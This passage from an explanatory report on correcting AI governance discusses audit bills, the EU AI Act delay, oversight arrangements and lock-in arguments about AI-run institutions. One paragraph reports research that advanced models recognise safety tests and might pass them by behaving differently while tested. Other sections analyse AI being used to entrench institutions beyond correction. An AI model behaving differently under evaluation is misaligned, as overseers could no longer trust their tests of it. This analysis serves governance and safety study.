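SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. Its original version let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, promoted the bill. AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

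AI companies may support such bills because they want credible outside checks. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals is at a disadvantage, which a common standard reduces. A developer that believes its systems are safe also benefits if an auditor the public trusts can confirm it.

The other explanation is that the bills protect large companies, which can afford an audit more easily than a new rival can. A defence against lawsuits is also worth most to a developer with millions of users, and a certificate might persuade legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary.

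Support for AB 1405 is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because the bill as introduced offered developers no legal protection. But it put its duties on auditors, so supporting it committed developers to little. We would learn more if legislators proposed the same audits without the defence against lawsuits and let the state assign the auditors. Companies that still supported such a bill would probably want the checks themselves.

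### Can Europe correct the AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It sets separate requirements for developers of general-purpose models.

The EU lawmakers who wrote the AI Act expected to have to revise it. The Act as passed requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on how well the supervision system works and review the whole Act by August 2029, then repeat both every four years.

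The Commission can make some changes without new legislation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can move this threshold, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months. It may need to do so often, because Ball estimates that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year. If developers need only a fifth as much computing each year for the same result, they could match a model at the threshold with 2 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 4 × 10²³ after two, and the presumption would not cover these equally capable models.

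The starting dates for the duties in the EU AI Act are written into the Act itself, so changing them took a new law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. They now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

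There is good evidence that the original timetable was a mistake. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new law's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess how an inspector would interpret duties such as human oversight. Rost reports that 14 of the 27 member states had named no authority by the deadline. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the core requirements haven't changed, which suggests that companies didn't simply get what they wanted, since they would presumably have wanted lighter duties as well as later ones.

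But the timing suggests pressure. The standards were already late when the Commission refused a pause in July 2025, so their lateness alone can't explain why it changed its mind four months later. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, connects the changes to a growing political debate about European competitiveness. The delay also has a lasting benefit for companies, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore avoid the duties for years, while a rival that starts in January 2028 must comply from the first day. The Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to put such tools on the market before the duties begin.

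The delay also left its causes in place. In October 2026 member states were still setting up authorities, according to a data-protection lecturer quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Germany has since made progress, giving the main role to its Federal Network Agency (Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026)). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU postponed them without correcting them. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

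The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter's test. Companies campaigned for a delay and got one, but nobody has shown that enforcing the duties without standards or inspectors would have protected the public better. Most likely, the EU corrected a real error in the timetable and pressure determined when it admitted the error. No one can yet say whether the duties are right, because the EU revised them before they applied to anyone.

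Colorado also postponed its law on high-risk AI, but unlike the EU, it changed the duties as well as the date. The state passed the law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued to stop the original, but no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

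### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring list its four commitments: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Illinois, by contrast, has passed a law requiring safety audits from 2028.

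The accord will produce results sooner. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If those standards prove faulty, the companies can rewrite them at their next meeting, but they can also weaken them then, and no outsider has a legal right to object. In Illinois, a company that dislikes the audits has to persuade the legislature to change the law, and so does an auditor who finds that the audits check the wrong things.

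Congress could still overrule the states. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits. After the election, Trahan proposed to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to this and that she may go ahead without him. Such a federal minimum would let Illinois fix a mistake in the national rules by going further, but it would not let a state try looser rules.

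### Six arrangements compared

Rost compared six ways of governing AI, or technology like it, on six criteria. Two of the criteria concern correction: whether outsiders have enough authority to correct or halt an AI system, and whether the arrangement would keep working if part of it failed. He rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Arrangement | Power to correct | Resilience | Main reason |
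|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Adequate | Adequate | Courts and states can restrict it, but nobody oversees it nationally |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical AI | Strong | Strained | It can recall products, but has lost about 15% of its staff |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Adequate | It has broad powers on paper, but many authorities aren't working yet |
| International nuclear inspections | Strained | Adequate | States can leave the treaty, but the system has survived crises |
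| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained | It can't compel a company to do anything |
| Voluntary company commitments | Strained | Failing | Companies can correct themselves, but nobody outside can make them |

Rost concludes that both qualities depend more on how well people design an institution than on how capable the AI is. An official can order a company to switch off a system without understanding how it works. He found more consistent problems with other criteria, such as whether people affected by a decision can understand and contest it.

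Rost's sample is too small to establish this. One person made all the ratings, and the nuclear case is only an analogy. The arrangements that govern the most capable systems are also the newest and weakest, so he can't separate the effect of capable AI from that of poor design. Some ratings are debatable. Rost asked whether outsiders can correct a system, yet he rated voluntary commitments above the British institute because companies can correct themselves. He acknowledges that another reviewer might rate the commitments as failing. The study deals more with whether an overseer can correct an AI system than with whether anyone can correct the overseer's rules. The FDA, for example, can withdraw a faulty device quickly and still keep a faulty procedure for years.

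### Changes approved in advance

AI software in medicine may need frequent updates, and a full FDA review of each one would delay improvements. A December 2022 law partly addresses this problem by letting a company submit a plan for future changes along with its device.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible tumours on lung scans. It submits a plan to the FDA to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release only versions that still find at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release any retrained version that passes, but it needs a new review if it wants the software to detect heart disease as well.

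Rost thinks rules for the most capable AI systems could work this way, with a compulsory outside review whenever a company goes beyond the limits it agreed in advance. Companies' own safety policies already set similar limits, but the companies enforce them themselves. The procedure's weak point is that it relies on tests. Software for lung scans doesn't detect that it is being tested, but Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with accuracy approaching 80%, so a model might pass by behaving differently during the test. A company can also tune its product to a fixed test until a pass means very little.

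### Making public rules easier to correct

Legislators could apply the same idea by specifying in a law, in advance, what evidence would change a rule. Which features of the law help depends on why people fail to correct the rule.

| Cause | Feature that helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People would lose by the change | A public fund pays auditors, and the state assigns them | The fund's managers become incumbents |
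| Officials don't see or admit the error | Companies must report incidents, and an independent body publishes them | Companies report late, or define incidents narrowly |
| Officials see the error but can't act | An agency can update thresholds and approve planned changes in advance | The agency uses the power to weaken the rules |

Better administration does not by itself make errors easier to see. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable, more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that efficient offices deal with failures internally, so the public never learns of them. The data can't rule out that capable governments simply have fewer failures. An independent body that collected reports directly would help settle the question.

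Regular reviews work better when inaction has a consequence, as with Texas agencies, which expire unless the legislature renews them. The AI Act requires the Commission to write reports, but the Act stays the same if everyone ignores them.

An objection to all these powers is that a rule that is easy to improve is also easy to weaken. British ministers used their powers to narrow their institute's remit. An American president can rewrite executive orders in a day and can now dismiss the heads of most agencies that Congress might put in charge of AI.

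A second body with a veto helps only if it blocks more bad changes than good ones. Suppose an agency can change a rule alone, and 60% of its proposed changes would bring a gain of 10 while 40% would bring a loss of 10. The average gain is 2 per proposed change. If a parliamentary committee blocks 20% of the good changes and 70% of the bad ones, the average rises to 3.6. But if the committee is merely slow and blocks 60% of both, the average falls to 0.8, and the country would be better off without the committee.

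Another answer is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen, as Trahan's federal minimum would for the states. This protects the public when the most likely mistake is a rule that is too weak. But if Raposo is right that Europe's rules for high-risk systems are too strict, it would make that mistake harder to correct. A fairer safeguard is to require anyone who tightens or loosens a rule to publish the evidence and set a date for checking the result. Europe could have done this in 2026 by stating how many national authorities and finished standards it expected by December 2027, and what would happen if they were late again.

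## Could advanced AI make institutions impossible to correct?

Voters can remove members of the European Parliament who refuse to correct the AI Act, and even a dictator who refuses every correction eventually dies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think AI could remove such limits. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written for the research organisation Forethought, they argue that people could use AI to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years. By AI they mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that such an institution would be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

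Lock-in usually means that nobody can change an arrangement in practice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the word more broadly, for any point after which there is much less uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. By their definition, a ruler has locked in his rule if he could give up power but almost certainly never will.

### How an institution could stop changing

Regimes have changed because leaders died, later generations reinterpreted the founders' aims, soldiers and officials switched sides, or rivals overtook them. How much each of these matters is uncertain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

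| Why institutions change now | What AI could do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Founders die and others reinterpret their aims | Preserve an AI system that knows those aims in detail | Copies that no single event can destroy |
| Officials and soldiers defect | Do every essential job | A reliable way to give AI the intended aims and keep them from changing |
| Rivals overtake or invade | Watch possible rivals and outnumber them | Military and economic dominance from the start |

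Storing the founders' aims is the easiest part. A written constitution can't answer questions its authors never considered, but the founders could store an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with them. Extra copies would protect it from damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given passage, the chance that most copies have one is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent, and it doesn't help if the original was wrong.

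Faithful enforcement is harder. Suppose a constitution gives every adult a vote, and 200 years later people ask whether this includes digital copies of human minds. The stored AI has to learn what these are before it can answer, and learning may change its values, as experience changes people's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting several fresh copies of the AI, giving each a different account of the facts and comparing their answers. The institution could also test its working systems, have other systems supervise them and regularly reset them to an earlier state. If a question kept causing disagreement, the institution could stop its systems from considering it.

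None of this helps unless developers can give an AI the aims they intend. Nobody can yet do that reliably, which is why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban competing AI.

They are confident about storage and defence but less certain about enforcement. Enforcement also depends on dominance. An institution can avoid changes in its values by refusing to learn or adopt new technology, but a country that did this would fall behind its rivals. Stagnation is safe only for an institution without rivals, and no state has ever been in that position. They explain how an institution might keep such dominance, but assume that somebody has already achieved it.

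Another risk is that the original aims may be lost as AI systems are replaced with better ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could guarantee what its AI systems will refuse to do, points out that steering many generations of systems is presumably harder than steering one. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the original aims, the chance that they survive 100 generations is about 37%. Developers would also have to suppress their own ability to change a system's goals, an ability that many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

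### MacAskill's estimate

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument. He thinks people could have lasting effects even without an AI that guards a constitution. Leaders who stopped ageing could stay in power indefinitely. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. People might also design the next generation to share their values, which would leave a dictator with no opponents to watch. Or they might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a particular belief.

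Disruptions would also be rarer once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented, or once a single power dominated the world. Even without such a power, defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever first settled a star system could hold it indefinitely.

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the 40 after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether such a government could last forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The table shows the chance that each of three regimes survives, if each has a 10% risk of falling in its first ten years.

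| Time since the start | Risk stays at 10% every ten years | Risk is 10% per period, and each period is twice as long as the last | Periods double in length and the risk per period halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 150 years | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| About 10,000 years | Almost 0% | 35% | 81% |
| About 10 million years | Almost 0% | 12% | 81% |

Only the last regime has a real chance of lasting forever. A note in the collected edition of Forethought's *Better Futures* essay series explains that, for a regime to have such a chance, its yearly risk of ending has to fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since the regime began. The regime in the third column doesn't meet this condition, but it still has about a one in eight chance of lasting ten million years.

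MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For a future equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, variance would fall by a third if events by 2100 either raised the chance of the good outcome to 79% or lowered it to 21%. On this estimate, this century's events would matter a great deal but leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

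MacAskill presents the estimate as his own view and doesn't derive it from a calculation. He cites forecasts from the website Metaculus of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100. But he gives no comparable figures for the chance that one power will then dominate, or that it will entrench itself.

The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds much of his reasoning robust but objects that lower variance doesn't imply a change in the future's expected value. In the example, the average is 50 both before and after. To raise it, people would have to know beforehand which actions lead to 79% and which to 21%. The post suggests that even immortal leaders might be good for the world if they learned more from their mistakes than mortal leaders do.

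### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had already criticised the idea of lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change, and software decays even though anyone can copy it perfectly. Immortality doesn't bring dominance either, because many immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, came close to explaining permanent control, and he doubted it would happen.

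The comparison with nations works less well against the later argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, because nations change partly through new people joining them, whereas an AI-run institution could keep going back to the original AI. Software is a better comparison. An old program can fail without any change to its code because the machines and programs around it have changed. A perfectly preserved set of aims could become useless in the same way, unless the institution could also stop the world from changing.

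Competition is a more immediate obstacle. Several American and Chinese companies were developing advanced AI in 2026, and none was close to the dominance that the lock-in argument requires. MacAskill answers that AI may speed up its own development so much that a small lead becomes decisive. He adds that rivals might end their competition with a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce.

Hanson also thought MacAskill's remedy was dangerous. In his book, MacAskill favoured a "long reflection", in which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. He also wanted international rules to limit competition between countries and cultures. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to enforce those limits might itself cause lock-in.

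Founders might also regret getting exactly the institution they asked for, because if they described their aims badly, it would preserve the mistake. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone has noticed them.

One way to reduce this danger is to preserve a procedure for correction instead of a particular policy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could resist every change except those from an approved source, such as a vote. This could permanently secure Popper's rule that governments must be removable, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a fair vote. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes constitutions for AI models with some fixed commitments and other parts open to revision, and raises a similar question about who should have custody of the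 document.

### If governments no longer need people

Institutions could also become harder to correct without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and laws are practical to enforce because most people obey them voluntarily. If AI replaces people in these roles, governments will have less reason to respond when their policies harm people.

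Suppose bad schools reduce people's earnings by a fifth, and the government takes 30% of earnings in tax. If people earn $60 of every $100 the economy produces, roughly their share in the United States for the past century, bad schools cost the government $3.60 in lost tax, so it gains by spending $3 to improve them. If AI does most of the work and people earn $15, bad schools cost the government $0.90, and spending the same $3 would lose money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an educated workforce makes rulers less likely to block change, but that effect would also weaken if rulers could tax AI instead.

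An elected government might still improve schools to win votes, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less too, as politicians come to rely on AI advice that neither they nor voters can properly judge.

Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people. The evidence that oil weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time and found no general sign that growing reliance on oil made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But its government still needs people to work, police the streets and serve in the army.

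Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people who lose jobs or influence to organise and countries with different institutions to respond differently, so he doubts that the whole world will drift the same way without serious conflict. His examples include the Luddites and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The screenwriters won limits on its use because studios still needed them, while the Luddites lost to employers who had machines to replace them. This suggests that resistance works best while people are still needed, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' main claim and makes the timing of any resistance important.

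Losing human expertise could make it hard for an institution to stop relying on AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, argues that once an institution has lost enough expertise, ordinary incentives will keep it from paying to rebuild that expertise. If a permit office lets AI decide every application for 20 years, its staff may no longer be able to tell when the AI is wrong. They could still have the legal right to overrule it, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people also need practical ways to contest or replace a system to keep their influence over it.

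### How AI could help people correct institutions

AI could also make faults easier to find. An inspector with access to an AI system could test its fairness by submitting 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often the decisions differ. She can't test a human clerk this way, because a clerk can't judge the same application twice as if seeing it for the first time. A dictator could use the same kind of test to check his AI systems' loyalty.

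AI could also make rules easier to revise. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney, working with Stanford researchers, used AI to search the city's laws for requirements that officials write reports. The search found about 500, and he proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. The city's elected supervisors still had to approve the changes.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, wanted to use AI to help remove half of about 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had reportedly used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had wrongly marked several rules as based on a misunderstanding of the law. Faster revision helps agencies remove bad rules, but they can remove good ones just as quickly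 if nobody has time to check the results.

ProPublica described a similar problem in June 2025. DOGE had used AI to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica could explain these errors because it had obtained the program, including its written instructions. A human official who had skimmed the contracts might have left no record of doing so. AI can therefore make official decisions easier to examine, but only if outsiders can get the records.

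AI might even make a promised pension believable to Acemoglu and Robinson's king. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise between them. If the AI controlled the pension money and enough force to protect it, the king could safely allow the railways. But then no later government could overrule the AI, even if the bargain turned out to be a mistake.

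### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes putting sunset clauses in all major new laws and institutions. He thinks this would be especially useful for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should control an international AGI project. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years because he thought the earth belongs to the living.

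The period before a law expires could also depend on the amount of computing done, since AI may make events move much faster. If a law expires once the total computing done since it took effect reaches 20 times the first year's amount, and annual computing doubles every year, the law will end during its fifth year.

MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements in 1964, and the fact that these were temporary helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. Negotiations on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the new terms, which came into force in 1973, reduced the American share of the votes.

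But the United States needed the other members, because an international telephone network is of little use if nobody abroad will connect to it. MacAskill's proposal leaves open who would enforce the expiry of an agreement on AGI. When a Texas agency expires, courts stop recognising its authority and the state stops funding it. But a government whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, judges and tax collectors could ignore the agreement's expiry date.

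Other countries would therefore have to secure the means of enforcement before any government became that powerful. They could insist that the AI systems stop working on the expiry date unless at least three of five countries send a code. If each country independently has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure to renew, the chance that at least three give in is about 6%. The incumbent might still retrain the systems or steal the codes, so the other countries would also need inspectors in its data centres and enough power to act on what the inspectors found.

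Expiry dates can also end good arrangements, such as a ban on a dangerous weapon. If an AGI project controls hazardous systems, its members may renew it despite serious faults because closing it seems too risky. They could reduce that pressure by agreeing on a caretaker at the start. If the members later could not agree on new terms, the caretaker would keep the systems secure but have no power to expand them.
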